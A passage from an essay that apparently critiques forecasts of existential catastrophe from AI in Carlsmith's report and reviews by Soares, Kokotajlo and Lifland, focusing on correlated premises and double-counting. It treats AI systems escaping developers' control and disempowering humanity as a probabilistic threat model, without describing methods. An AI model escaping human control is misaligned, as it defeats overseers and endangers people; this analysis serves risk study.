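(15.4% × 27.1%) + (84.6% × 95.8%) ≈ 85%.

The correlation adds 24 points here. The other 61 come from the 10% chance of each escape and from assuming that one escape is enough to doom humanity.

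These figures also depend on the developers' escapes being independent. If governments controlled the supply of advanced chips, for example, one measure might stop all thirty developers at once. If that measure had a 90% chance of working, correction would fail only 10% of the time, whether there were three developers or thirty. Lifland's argument therefore works only if no single coordinated measure is likely to restrain everyone who matters. Carlsmith shares some of this worry, since he was pessimistic about international coordination.

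### Counting the correlation twice

After multiplying the probabilities of the premises, Soares and Kokotajlo both say that the true total is higher than the product, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Raising the total is reasonable if the premise probabilities leave something out. But if a forecaster has already raised the probability of premise 5 because a world with a trillion dollars of damage is probably bad, raising the total for the same reason counts that evidence twice.

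In the three-world example, correct conditioning raises premise 5 from 42% to 71%, a factor of 1.7, and the chance of losing control is 27%. If the forecaster then multiplies that total by 1.7 again to account for the correlation, the result is 46%. This is impossible, because the damage happens in only 38% of worlds.

The same limit applies to Kokotajlo's figures. His first four numbers multiply to a 47% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, but he puts the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 65%. In a comment on the reviews, he says his real view is "somewhat more pessimistic" than the product of his steps, for reasons to do with the fallacy. Premise 5 can't account for the difference, because raising it from 95% to 100% would increase his total only from 44% to 46%.

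The extra risk must come from earlier steps whose probabilities he set too low, from catastrophes outside the six premises, or from both. If it all comes from the steps and he keeps 77% for the first, the other five must average about 97%. If it all comes from outside, about 64% of the worlds that have APS systems but don't satisfy all six premises must end in catastrophe anyway. Either is possible, but each is a substantial claim that invoking the "multiple-stage fallacy" doesn't establish. The adjustment would be easier to check if he revised the particular steps and multiplied again.

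Soares gives two reasons for going above 77%. First, some catastrophes don't satisfy all of his conditions, and adding these doesn't count anything twice. Second, his conditional probabilities would probably rise if he thought about them longer. Such a rise can't take the total for the three steps above 85%, the probability he gives to the first. His 95% for the merged last step should already account for the narrow band of capability, the wasted warnings and whatever connects them, so that step can rise by at most five percentage points.

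Deferring to experts can cause the same error. According to Carlsmith's summary, Kokotajlo also argued from "minimal deference to pessimists". For example, a reader who gives Soares's 77% even a one-in-ten chance of being right must put the total risk at 7.7% or more, which is above Carlsmith's 5%. But a reader who has already raised the probability of premise 5 because of Soares's arguments shouldn't also give his estimate full weight when adjusting the total, because that estimate rests largely on the same arguments. Some further increase may be fair, because experts often know more than they manage to write down.

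Lifland's estimate avoids the problem. His six numbers multiply to 30%, which he gives as his estimate for the six-step scenario. His estimate for existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way is roughly 35% to 40%, and the additional 5 to 10 points cover scenarios that the six steps leave out.
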